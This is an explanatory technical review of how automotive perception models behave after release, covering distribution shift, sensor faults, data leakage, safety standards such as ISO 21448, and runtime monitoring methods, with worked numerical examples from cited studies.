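# Machine-learning perception in vehicles after release: monitoring, model autonomy, adversarial attacks and data protection

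## How a perception model works in a vehicle on the road

A perception model is a trained model that identifies objects, lanes, signs or free space in sensor data. Carmakers use these models in driver assistance functions, such as lane keeping and automatic emergency braking, and in automated driving systems that need no driver for part or all of a trip. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which a perception system combines data from cameras, radar, lidar and ultrasonic sensors in real time. Radar measures distance with radio waves, and lidar uses laser pulses.

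Most perception models are deep neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights rather than on rules written by engineers. During training, software compares the network's output with human-annotated examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Engineers cannot tell from the finished weights what the network will output for a new image, so they have to test the network, and each test covers only the images used.

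### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second. Under full braking on a dry road, at about 8 m/s², it stops in 12 metres (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration). If a pedestrian steps onto the road 35 metres ahead, that leaves 23 metres, or a little over 1.6 seconds, for everything that has to happen before the car brakes fully. Each further tenth of a second adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance.

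**Sensing.** The camera produces a grid of coloured pixels, perhaps 30 times a second. The lidar produces a three-dimensional cloud of points, a few of which lie on the pedestrian. The radar picks up reflections and measures the distance, direction and speed along the line of sight of each one. All three sensors have gaps. A single camera image does not measure distance directly. A person who walks straight across the road has almost no speed of her own along the radar's line of sight, so her reflection can resemble that of a signpost.

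For each frame, a detection model outputs a list of detected objects. Each entry has a class (such as "pedestrian"), a box (four numbers that define a rectangle in the image) and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A lidar model outputs three-dimensional boxes in metres, each with a heading. Some models label every pixel as road, pavement or person instead of drawing boxes. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) treats both boxes and pixel labels as standard input for planning.

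The confidence score is not necessarily a probability. A score of 0.9 means the model is right nine times in ten only if someone has checked the scores against labelled data. These networks can also give high confidence to physically impossible results, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, which Pavlitska and colleagues list as a known weakness.

**Tracking.** One frame shows where the pedestrian is, but not where she is going. A tracker matches the new box to boxes from earlier frames, gives the object a number and estimates its speed. A common method, the Kalman filter, predicts where the object should be by now and then corrects the prediction:

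new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

In the simplest case K lies between 0 and 1, and it is larger when the measurement is precise than when the measurement is noisy. Trackers usually confirm an object only after several detections, then keep it through a few frames without one. The output is a track, which consists of an identity plus a position and a velocity, each with an uncertainty.

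Sensor fusion software combines data from several sensors into a single description of each object, for example by taking its class from the camera, its distance from the lidar and its speed from the radar. Some systems detect objects first and then fuse the resulting lists, while others fuse the raw data before detection. The designers must also decide in advance which result prevails when the sensors disagree, such as when the camera model detects a pedestrian and the radar detects nothing.

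**Planning and control.** The planner receives the fused object, predicts its path and compares that path with the car's own. Distance divided by closing speed gives the time to collision, about 2.5 seconds at the start of this example. If braking is necessary, the planner requests a deceleration and the controller turns the request into brake pressure. The planner works from the object list, not the image, so it does not respond to a pedestrian who is missing from the list.

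### False positives and false negatives

A false negative is a real object that the model fails to report. A false positive is a reported object that is not there or is something else. ISO 21448, a safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), gives an example of a false positive. A car's emergency braking system mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes, and the car behind may then run into the braking car.

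Engineers measure the two errors on labelled data. Recall is the share of real objects that the model finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. If a test set contains 100 pedestrians and the model reports 95, of which 90 are real, recall is 90% and precision is about 95%. The software discards detections below a confidence threshold, which designers can adjust to trade recall against precision. A lower threshold keeps more faint pedestrians at dusk, but also more shadows and posters mistaken for pedestrians.

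There is no standard figure for the threshold. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners at five companies for *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, and one of them wondered whether finding 99% of boxes was enough and how to weigh precision against recall.

Per-frame percentages alone are also a poor guide to how the vehicle will perform. Frames a thirtieth of a second apart show nearly the same picture, so whatever hides a pedestrian in one tends to hide her in the next. If a model misses her in one frame of ten, five misses in a row are therefore likelier than the one in 100,000 that independent misses would give. An engineer told Habibullah and colleagues that his team runs several algorithms on several sensors in parallel, so that they are very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. This works to the extent that the sensors fail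 for different reasons, but heavy rain, for example, can degrade the camera and the lidar together.

An error in the model's output does not always cause a driving error. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the supplier Bosch, gives the example of an unfamiliar sign that orders drivers to stop. If the model mistakes it for a different sign with the same meaning, the car still stops.

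### Where a function may drive, and who steps in

Every driving function has an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to work. A motorway function might be designed for divided roads that are dry or wet but not snow-covered, at speeds up to 130 km/h. The vehicle has to recognise when it leaves these conditions, and the practitioners in the Habibullah interviews named this task, "ODD exit detection", as a separate difficulty.

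An ODD is described in words, which cannot specify an image down to its pixels. Abrecht and colleagues point out that even a single intersection has a practically infinite number of possible images. An input can therefore lie well inside the ODD and still be unlike anything in the training data, such as a new type of vehicle on a permitted road. Engineers call this an out-of-distribution (OOD) input.

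How much a perception error matters depends on who is watching the road. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the common scale for driving automation, with six levels from 0 to 5. Three of these levels matter most here, and each applies only within a limited operational design domain (ODD).

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback |
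|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A user who is ready to take over |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System |

The fallback is the driver, simpler function or controlled stop that takes over when perception or another part of the system is no longer reliable. At level 2, the driver supervises all the time and must notice any pedestrian the system misses. At level 3, according to the joint ISO and SAE edition of the scale, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the system prompts the user to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. At level 4, the system must bring the car to a safe stop without help, for instance by switching on the hazard lights and parking on the shoulder.

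A level of driving automation applies to the function in use, not to the car. Automatic emergency braking has no level because SAE International excludes systems that intervene only for a moment. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) found that the scale does not give its users the clarity they need, but adds that a clearly better one is hard to devise.

A level 3 handover would come too late for the pedestrian at 35 metres, because the user has several seconds to take over while the car reaches the pedestrian in 2.5. More fundamentally, the car would not request a handover at all. In the SAE definition, either a system failure or an exit from the ODD triggers the fallback. A missed pedestrian on a clear day is neither, since the camera works and the road is a permitted one. ISO 21448 widens the definition so that discovering a weakness in the function can also trigger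 the fallback. A runtime monitor in the vehicle has to make that discovery by judging, during driving, whether the perception output is trustworthy.

### What changes at release

Engineers can retrain a model every week before release, but the carmaker normally fixes its weights at release. After that, the model does not learn from what the car encounters and changes only when the manufacturer installs new weights, often through a wireless (over-the-air) update. Fixing the weights keeps the test results valid, because they apply only to the weights that were tested, but it also means that the model does not adapt as the streets change. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many datasets, so a model would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. Such a difference between the data in use and the training data is called a distribution shift.

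On the road, there are also no annotations to check the model's output against. In development, each test frame comes with them, so a program can count the errors, although the annotations are imperfect too. One practitioner told Habibullah and colleagues that annotators probably mark people less accurately in scenes from rainy nights. ISO notes that a complete and objective description of a scene, the "ground truth", can exist only in simulation, and that a vehicle or a human driver has only an incomplete and possibly wrong projection of it. A car therefore cannot compute its own recall. If the model misses a pedestrian and nothing happens, the car's data may hold no trace of the error. Otherwise, the evidence is indirect, such as a driver who brakes hard when the system did not, or a radar track with no matching camera object.

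Computing power in a car is also limited. The network must finish within a fraction of a second on hardware with a fixed price and power budget. Developers therefore shrink their networks, for instance by pruning, which removes weights that contribute little. Pavlitska and colleagues warn that this typically reduces accuracy or robustness. Any checks must run within the same limits. One practitioner in the Habibullah study said that a car full of redundant sensors and computers might drain its battery after only a few minutes of driving. This was presumably an exaggeration, but a second model that checks the first does need computing power too.

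No single company knows the whole system. The carmaker knows the vehicle, its brakes and its customers, while the supplier knows the perception model and the data behind it. The Habibullah interviews show how they combine this knowledge: the supplier presents its safety assumptions, the carmaker analyses the hazards for the whole vehicle and derives requirements from them, and both review the safety argument together. Drawing on the same interviews, Heyn and colleagues found that the companies struggle to specify to each other what data and annotations they need. The participants all came from the Swedish industry and spoke in 2021 and 2022, so the details may differ elsewhere.

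A further interview study at five companies, *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), concluded that strict protection of intellectual property can block access to a model's inner states. Without that access, the companies cannot relate the model's confidence to its actual performance. For example, a carmaker may receive a confidence score of 0.9 for a detected pedestrian without knowing how often detections with that score are correct.

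### Faults, limits and attacks

The standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, such as a failed camera or a software bug. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise even when a function works as designed, because its specification is incomplete or the technology is not capable enough.

A failure to detect a pedestrian on a clear day usually falls under ISO 21448. Pavlitska and colleagues object that neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks. The criticism is fair about the lack of detail, but according to the introduction to ISO 21448, its concerns apply in particular to systems that use machine learning. The 2022 edition added a chapter on the period after release, under which manufacturers should watch for new risks in the field. The standard expressly excludes cybersecurity,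 which ISO/SAE 21434 covers.

Ordinary perception errors and attacks are much harder to tell apart in a recording from the road than in theory. Abrecht and colleagues describe two ways in which a car can miss a stop sign. In one, the training data did not contain that type of sign. In the other, someone has placed an adversarial patch in the scene, a printed pattern made to cause the error. The model reports no stop sign in either case, but the remedies differ, since more training data may fix the first problem and do little against the second.

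### How the issues connect

Suppose the model misses the pedestrian at 35 metres and the driver brakes in time. To monitor the model, the carmaker's engineers need recordings of the camera frames, the lidar points and the model's output from those seconds, because a "driver braked" log entry will not explain the miss.

The recording shows the pedestrian's face, perhaps the number plates of parked cars, and the place and time of the drive. These are personal data, meaning data about an identifiable person, and the law restricts how they are handled. The pedestrian did not buy the car and has not agreed to be recorded. If the carmaker blurs her face or deletes the recording early, it protects her but may also remove information the engineers need to find the cause.

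If they do find it, they retrain the model and send out an update. The updated model may detect this pedestrian but miss another whom the old one detected, so the earlier test results are no longer enough to establish how well it performs, and monitoring has to start again.

An attacker can exploit this loop. If a pattern on a jacket caused the miss and the engineers attribute it to poor lighting, they will fix the wrong problem. An attacker can also tamper with the recordings used for training. In their risk assessment, Pavlitska and colleagues consider an attacker who adds manipulated images to the training data so that the next model fails in situations the attacker chose. They rate this attack as easy to carry out and high in risk. The rating is their judgement, not an experimental result, but it means that a carmaker that learns from its fleet has to check where each image came from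 before training on it.

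## Why a released model gets worse

A perception model can miss more pedestrians this year than last year even though its weights have not changed. The cause may be a change in the scenes the car encounters, how often each kind of object appears, the correct label for a given scene, or the sensor. Engineers need to identify the cause to choose the right fix, such as cleaning a dirty lens or adding training data for an unfamiliar sign. In some cases the model was never as good as its test score suggested.

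### Three changes in the data

To separate the causes, statisticians write x for the input, here the sensor data of one frame, and y for the correct labels. P(x) describes how often each input occurs, P(y) how often each label occurs, and P(y|x) how likely a label is to be correct for a given input. The data as a whole follow

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

and training fits the model to this distribution as it stood in the training data.

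P(x) changes when the inputs look different but their content stays the same. In heavy rain a pedestrian appears as a dark, blurred shape, but an annotator would still label her a pedestrian. Engineers call this covariate shift. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) lists bad weather and sensor hardware defects among its causes.

P(y) changes when some objects become more or less common. Suppose cyclists make up 1% of the road users in the training data and 10% in the city where the buyer drives. Each cyclist looks the same as before, but if the model detects cyclists less reliably than cars, its average recall falls. The network has also learned how common each class was in training, so it will tend to label a narrow, distant shape a pedestrian when it could be either a pedestrian or a cyclist.

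P(y|x) changes when the same input needs a different label. A round sign with a red border and the number 50 means 50 km/h in France and 50 mph, about 80 km/h, in Britain, so a model that reports the speed limit must give a different answer for the same picture in each country. New vehicle types can have the same effect. Once a carmaker adds a class for electric scooters, the label "pedestrian" is wrong for their riders, although the picture is the same.

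On the road these changes usually arrive together. Winter brings snow, which changes P(x), and keeps many cyclists at home, which changes P(y).

### The same model in a different mix of conditions

A model's average performance can fall even if it performs exactly as before in every single condition. Take a model with invented figures: it finds 98% of pedestrians on clear days and 85% on rainy nights, so it misses 2% and 15%. If rainy nights make up 5% of driving, the overall miss rate is

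0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 15% = 2.65%

If the carmaker then sells the car in a rainier, more northerly country, where rainy nights make up 20% of driving, the miss rate becomes

0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 15% = 4.6%

The car now misses 46 pedestrians in every 1,000 instead of 26 or 27, an increase of about 74%.

Strictly speaking, the weights in this sum should be shares of pedestrians, not of driving time. If only half as many people are out on rainy nights, those nights account for about 11% of pedestrians, and the miss rate rises to 3.4% rather than 4.6%.

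An engineer cannot tell from the overall miss rate alone whether the customers moved, the model fails in the rain or a camera has slipped out of place. With the original mix of conditions, the miss rate would also reach 4.6% if recall on rainy nights fell from 85% to 46%, or if recall on clear days fell from 98% to about 96%. Engineers therefore need to break the results down by condition, which requires a record of the conditions.

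Real detectors show the same pattern with a wider gap. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), Taylor, Picón and Dhakal tested YOLOv8x, a widely used detector trained on a general image collection. They set its confidence threshold so that it would miss at most 20% of objects on clear days in BDD100K, a large set of driving images. At night the same threshold missed 28% to 36%. A separate night threshold brought the misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for any planner to use. This is a small university project, still partly at the planning stage, but it illustrates how a threshold that suits conditions on the day of release may be wrong for the season in which the car is sold.

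### How much night, rain and a new city cost

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them, without further training, on ACDC, a dataset of driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Their main score, mAP50, summarises precision and recall over all confidence thresholds and averages the result over cars, buses, trucks and people. A detected box counts as correct if its overlap with the annotated box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The table gives each detector's score on clear days and its relative loss in the other conditions.

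| Detector | mAP50, clear days | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

Every detector performed worst at night. YOLO11m, the best detector on clear days, found 55% of the annotated people by day and 36% at night. Its precision for people barely changed, from 75% to 74%, so its decline in detecting people came almost entirely from missing more of them.

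The night images contain only 22 trucks and 57 buses, so the large losses for these vehicles, including a drop of 73% to 91% for trucks, are uncertain. YOLO11m found 5 of the 22 trucks, and finding one more would have raised its recall by almost 5 points. DETR scored only 0.28 on clear days, so it may have been badly trained, and its poor result is weak evidence about the transformer design it represents.

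Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses solely to weather and light, but their experiment cannot show this because the dataset changes along with the conditions. ACDC has different cameras, streets and annotators, and they report no scores for clear days in ACDC. The fog result suggests that the change of dataset alone did little harm, unless the fog scenes were easy in other ways.

The study also compared confidence scores with how often the detections were right. Abrecht and colleagues had warned that this match gets worse on data unlike the training data. The match did get worse for Faster R-CNN and DETR, which were already poorly matched on clear days, but the three YOLO detectors stayed within about two percentage points on average in every condition. However, the measure covers only the boxes a detector reports, so a detector can have accurate confidence scores and still miss two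 people in three. A runtime monitor that relies on confidence alone cannot detect those misses either.

The clearest recent experiment on a change of region tested driving plans rather than detections. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) studied planners that turn sensor data directly into a path for the car. The benchmark, NAVSIM, replays recorded drives from four cities and scores each plan out of 100, deducting points for leaving the road, hitting or nearly hitting something, and making slow progress. When the researchers removed Pittsburgh from the training data, two planners lost about 11 points on Pittsburgh scenes and less than one point in the other cities. A simple model without cameras or lidar lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so most of the planners' loss seems to come from what they had learned to recognise there. Poh and colleagues acknowledge that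 an earlier experiment found no such drop for another planner, but that test used partly re-rendered scenes, where a memorised street may help less.

### When the sensor changes

A sensor can also deteriorate on a route that has not changed at all. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed how this happens in cameras, lidar and radar:

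- As a lidar's laser diodes age, they emit less light and the detection range shrinks. A worn scanning mechanism narrows the field of view.
- Camera pixels die and leave permanent dark or bright dots. Condensation and raindrops on the lens hide parts of the scene.
- Dirt or water on a radar's cover weakens the signal.
- Heat and vibration slowly move a sensor out of alignment, a fault known as calibration drift.
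- Errors in the sensor's own software corrupt the data before they reach the perception model.

These faults can also act together. The review assigns hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262, and outside influences such as rain and dirt to ISO 21448. A worn lidar and a muddy one therefore fall under different safety analyses, even though both may return too few points. Possenti and colleagues have published software that adds 94 such faults to recorded data, but they have not measured how the faults affect detection.

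Most cameras for driver assistance look through the windscreen, which makes the glass part of the optics. *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving* (2024) treats ageing, heating and stone chips in the windscreen as causes of shifts in the data that reach the network. Replacing the windscreen can also shift the data suddenly, because the new glass may bend light slightly differently and the workshop has to realign the camera behind it.

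Misalignment matters most when software combines camera and lidar. To place a lidar point in the camera image, the software uses a stored description of the two sensors' relative position and orientation. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) points out that every such system assumes this description is correct. If the camera turns by half a degree, a point 35 metres away lands about 30 cm off, which is more than half the width of a pedestrian. At 100 metres the error is almost 90 cm. This changes P(y|x) as well as P(x), because the same pixel now corresponds to a different place on the road.

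*MambaFusion* (2026), which presents a detector that fuses camera and lidar data, gives a rough idea of how much misalignment lowers detection performance. In a simulation that rotated the cameras but not the lidar, the detector kept 96.7% of its normal score at half a degree of error, and 98.1% with a correction module. The module's advantage grew to 6.5 points at two degrees. A loss of about 3% is small next to the losses at night, but the figure averages over all objects, comes from the module's developers and covers only rotation, not dirt or ageing.

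Comparable figures for dirt on the lens are hard to find. Research has concentrated on recognising the dirt, and even that is uncertain, since *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) notes that different annotators may grade the same dirty patch differently.

### Following one system over the years

All of these experiments compare conditions at a single point in time. To measure ageing directly, researchers would have to keep one model fixed and test it on labelled data from each later period. *Drift Happens* (2026) describes a table for this purpose, in which each row is a model trained on data up to a certain date and each column is a period of test data. The scores in a row from the training date onwards show how well the model holds up over time. An ordinary test set comes from the same period as the training data, so it fills only one cell of that row, and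 the score there can be high even if later scores fall.

No published study appears to have filled in such a table for the perception model of a production car. Carmakers with connected fleets may have the recordings, but they would still need to annotate a comparable sample from every period.

Figures from other fields are a weak substitute. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) followed models on FMoW, a dataset of satellite images, and found that a model adapted by ordinary fine-tuning stayed acceptable for about five years on average, with significant drift after about six. Some models had not drifted by the end of the observation period, so the true times could be longer. Five years is not a reliable estimate for a pedestrian detector, because land seen from above changes at a different pace from traffic and satellite images are not affected by chipped windscreens.

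### Scores that were too high before release

A model may also seem to get worse after release because its earlier test scores were inflated. If the test data overlap with the training data, the model can score well by memorizing scenes, and its performance seems to drop as soon as it processes new ones. Engineers call this overlap data leakage, which here does not mean a privacy breach. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines the term more generally as information that enters training but would not normally be available in use.

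Driving data leak easily between training and test sets because successive camera frames are nearly identical. If software assigns frames to the two sets at random, nearly every test frame has a close neighbour in the training set. The same happens on a larger scale when cars drive the same streets repeatedly.

Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, asked ten practitioners at one carmaker about their experience. One had pooled images from several vehicles and split them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. Another had found recordings of the same place, driven in opposite directions, on both sides of the split. A third became suspicious when a model did unexpectedly well in situations for which the team had little data. One team was short of data and deliberately allowed leakage in a pilot study, but never released the model.

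All six participants who prepared data or built and tested models had encountered leakage, some of them in academic or private projects. The four system designers and verification engineers had not encountered it in their own work. Those who had seen it in industry said it was discovered in early trials, long before production. This is somewhat reassuring, but interviews can reveal only the leaks that somebody noticed.

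The engineers find overlap by comparing images with a similarity measure or grouping them by GPS position. They prevent it by splitting the data by time and place, and several recommended a permanent test set that nobody alters. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) offers a further check, which is to add some leakage deliberately and see how far the score rises. In a trial on one industrial dataset, Cirrus, the score rose markedly on a clean split but never by more than 5% on a split that already leaked.

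Overlap between training and test locations can inflate a model's score. Poh and colleagues found that 89.6% of the test scenes in the original NAVSIM split lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They made a new split by area, which cut the figure to 0.2%. They then trained each planner on both versions and compared the results on 7,941 scenes that neither version had used for training. The original split's training data often included other drives through the same places, and planners trained on it scored 3.4 to 6.1 points higher than those trained on the new split. The gap was 1.5 points for the model without sensors. For the planner with the largest gap, the difference was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed the same spot in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. Some of the planners drew roads that were outside the view of every camera.

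The same problem affects other public datasets. Poh and colleagues cite earlier work that found an overlap of about 85% in nuScenes and 54% in Argoverse 2, and models that draw road maps lost about half their accuracy once the overlap was removed. These results concern maps and driving plans. A pedestrian detector has less to gain from remembering a street, because the people on it change, but it may still learn which poles and posters to ignore.

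Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a leaky test gives a recall of 98% at release, the true recall in new places is 95%, and a careful check after a year of driving gives 94%. Recall has fallen by one point in use, and the other three points of the apparent drop come from the leaky test. Retraining on newer data would address the one-point fall, but testing on the same faulty split would overstate recall again.

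Overlap between training and test locations is more misleading for some vehicles than for others. A robotaxi that works in the city where its model was trained will drive on streets that were in the training data. A private car can go anywhere its ODD allows, so its score in new places is the relevant one.

### Where change over time fits among the safety concerns

Abrecht and colleagues put these problems into a wider list. By a safety concern they mean a source of weakness in a neural network, which certain conditions can turn into a wrong output. They extended an earlier list of nine, published in 2020, to fourteen:

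| Where the concern comes from | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| The open world | An ODD that no one can specify in full detail; data that do not cover the ODD; distribution shift over time |
| Data and datasets | Leakage; poor labels; biased data; domain mismatch |
| The neural network | Side effects of choices made in training; unreliable uncertainty estimates; brittleness (small changes in the input cause large changes in the output); behaviour that people cannot understand |
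| Analysis and evaluation | Gaps between what developers intend, specify and build; scores that ignore safety relevance; unknown behaviour in rare cases |

Only distribution shift over time directly concerns change after release. It covers the seasons, ageing sensors, and slower changes such as those in fashion and technology. Domain mismatch can look much the same in the data, but it comes from how a company collects them, for instance with a different camera, in another region or from a simulator. It can be present from the first day. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the two because the technical system cannot control changes in the world, even if the same method may detect both. Leakage is also relevant because it makes the figure against which a carmaker would measure any later decline unreliable.

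*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), which presents a method for arguing that AI-based autonomous systems are safe, cites the 2020 version of the list. Pavlitska and colleagues added the attacker's perspective. An object missing from the training data can cause an accident by chance, or someone can place it in front of the car on purpose. They rate the risk from deliberate placement as high and recommend more varied training data, detection of unfamiliar inputs and retraining.

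The main addition to the rules is ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, which supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), it recommends that developers base their safety requirements partly on weaknesses discovered in operation. For example, if a fleet misses pedestrians on rainy nights, detecting them in those conditions should become a requirement for the next model.

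The specification does not define how many misses are acceptable. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), it assumes that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, but this has not happened for level 3 systems. A carmaker could therefore find that its miss rate had risen from 2.65% to 4.6% and still have no agreed limit to compare it with.

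## Checking perception while the vehicle drives

Engineers can detect a rise in a model's miss rate only from labelled recordings, weeks or months after the drive. When a car misses a pedestrian, the warning must come within a fraction of a second, before any labels exist. A runtime monitor therefore checks for indirect signs of an error, such as a camera image unlike the training images or a pedestrian who vanishes between two frames.

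Most monitors take an input, turn it into a score, compare the score with a threshold and trigger a response if the score is on the wrong side. The response can range from discarding one image to handing control to a fallback. Engineers usually set the threshold using recorded data, for example at a value that 99% of ordinary frames stay below.

### What a monitor can check

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide monitors by what they check: whether the vehicle is inside its ODD, whether the input resembles the training data, and whether the model shows signs of an error. Their experiment uses a detector that has to find the runway in a camera image during aircraft landing. The same division applies to cars, but the error rates from the experiment may not carry over to them.

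An ODD monitor checks the operating conditions, often using different sensors from the one that feeds the model. In a car, its inputs could be speed, map position and the signal from a rain sensor. The score is a yes or no for each condition, with thresholds taken directly from the specification, such as a top speed of 130 km/h. In the landing experiment, the monitor rejects the image before the detector processes it. Most ODD monitors apply written rules, so engineers can verify and certify them much more easily than a neural network.

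Such a monitor can check only what the vehicle measures. The landing system's ODD required a runway with distinctive markings, an aircraft inside a defined approach cone, an unobstructed view of the runway, and clear daylight without bad weather. The monitor used the aircraft's position and attitude to check only the approach cone condition, because the dataset contained no information about weather or light.

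An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor compares the input with the training data. Dario and colleagues measured four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edge detail. They fitted a statistical distribution to each property over the training images and set thresholds at the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any property falls outside its thresholds.

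This simple method detects changes in appearance, such as unusual darkness or blur, but not changes in content, such as a deer on the road at noon. To find unfamiliar content, some monitors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Because the autoencoder has learned only from the training images, it tends to rebuild unfamiliar objects badly. The monitor uses the difference between the original and the copy as the score.

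A monitor of the model's own behaviour can use the values inside the network or its output. Dario and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitoring. The model's scope is the set of all inputs on which it is correct. Nobody can write down this set, because that would require the right answer for every possible image, so their OMS monitor approximates it. They ran the detector on the training images, kept the correct detections and recorded the values in the network's last layer for each one. They then grouped these records and drew a multi-dimensional box around each group. If the values for a new detection lie outside every box, the monitor rejects the image. The detector produces no such values for a runway it misses completely, so the method is in principle better suited to catching false positives than false negatives.

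A detector can process unfamiliar inputs correctly and still make errors on familiar ones. For example, it may find a pedestrian in a carnival costume that was absent from its training data, yet miss one in a grey coat. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor would raise a needless alarm about the costume and fail to flag the missed pedestrian.

Many methods that researchers call OOD detection use the network's internal values or its output. Dario and colleagues count these methods as OMS monitors, because an odd value inside the network can come from either an unusual image or a misreading of an ordinary one. They also count methods that estimate uncertainty as OMS monitors. One such method trains several models separately and uses their disagreement as the score, but five models need about five times the computing power of one.

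### Why high confidence does not mean the output is right

The easiest OMS monitor to build checks the model's confidence and raises an alarm when it is low. This works poorly because of the way a network calculates confidence. For each class k, the network produces a raw number z_k. A common formula, the softmax, turns these numbers into confidence scores:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The scores add up to 1, so each one expresses how strongly the model favours one class over the others it was trained to recognise. If a model was trained to recognise only pedestrians, cyclists and cars, and the camera records a deer, a score of 0.99 for "pedestrian" means that the deer resembles a pedestrian far more than a cyclist or a car. Some detectors allow for "none of these" by including a background class or scoring each class separately. Even so, training rewards confident answers on familiar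 images and usually does not teach the model how to score unfamiliar ones.

The energy score, an alternative that Dario and colleagues list, uses the same raw numbers but does not force them to add up to 1:

E(x) = −T × log Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

Here x is the input and T is a constant, often set to 1. Familiar inputs tend to produce large raw numbers and therefore low energy, so the monitor raises an alarm when the energy is above a threshold. For example, the raw numbers for pedestrian, cyclist and car might be 10, 4 and 3 for one object, and 4, −2 and −3 for another. The gaps between the classes are the same, so the softmax gives "pedestrian" 99.7% for both objects. The energies are −10.0 and −4.0, so a threshold of −6 would flag only the second object.

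The Mahalanobis distance is a score for the network's internal values, or features. Engineers run the training images through the network and calculate the average feature vector μ_c for each class c. They also calculate a covariance matrix C, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new input with features h, the score is the squared distance to the nearest class average:

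d²(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The matrix C⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. For example, suppose two uncorrelated features have an average of 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The point (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the average, so d² is 1. The point (0, 2) is at the same Euclidean distance from the average but is four standard deviations away, so d² is 16. A threshold of 9 for d² would flag only (0, 2).

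Both scores still depend on what the network has learned. If its features hardly distinguish a deer from a pedestrian, the deer will have a normal energy and lie close to the pedestrian average. Researchers developed most of these methods for models that give one label to a whole image. According to Dario and colleagues, few exist for object detectors, which have to find several objects in each image.

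### Consistency over time and between sensors

A monitor can also check whether the output makes physical sense. Within a tenth of a second, a pedestrian 20 metres ahead does not disappear, turn into a car or jump three metres to the side, which would require a speed of 108 km/h. Dario and colleagues cite monitors that check for vanishing objects, changing labels and boxes with an implausible size or position.

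The tracker already predicts where each object should be in the next frame, so the score can be the gap between the predicted and detected positions, divided by the uncertainty of the prediction. The monitor can raise an alarm if a track ends without an explanation such as a van driving in front of the pedestrian. This method works only for objects that the model has detected at least once, because a pedestrian whom the model misses from the start has no track.

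A second sensor can help with such a pedestrian. If the lidar model reports an object 20 metres ahead and the camera model reports nothing there, at least one of them is wrong. The score is the difference between the two object lists in class, position or size. The threshold has to allow for ordinary differences, because the lidar and camera differ in range and viewing angle and are never perfectly aligned. The comparison cannot show which sensor is right, and it detects no error when both miss the same person.

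### How to measure a monitor

Research papers mostly report two metrics. The first is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of bad frames the monitor catches against the share of good frames it wrongly flags, for every alarm threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad frame has a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

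If two bad frames score 0.9 and 0.6 and four good frames score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the bad frame scores higher in seven of the eight pairs of one bad and one good frame, so the AUROC is 0.875. The AUROC covers all thresholds, but a car runs with only one. The other common figure, the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, is therefore measured at a single threshold. It is the share of good frames the monitor flags when it catches 95% of bad ones. In this example, catching both bad frames means flagging one of the four good frames, so the rate is 25%. Readers need to check the definition in each paper, since some instead report the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the monitor accepts 95% of familiar ones.

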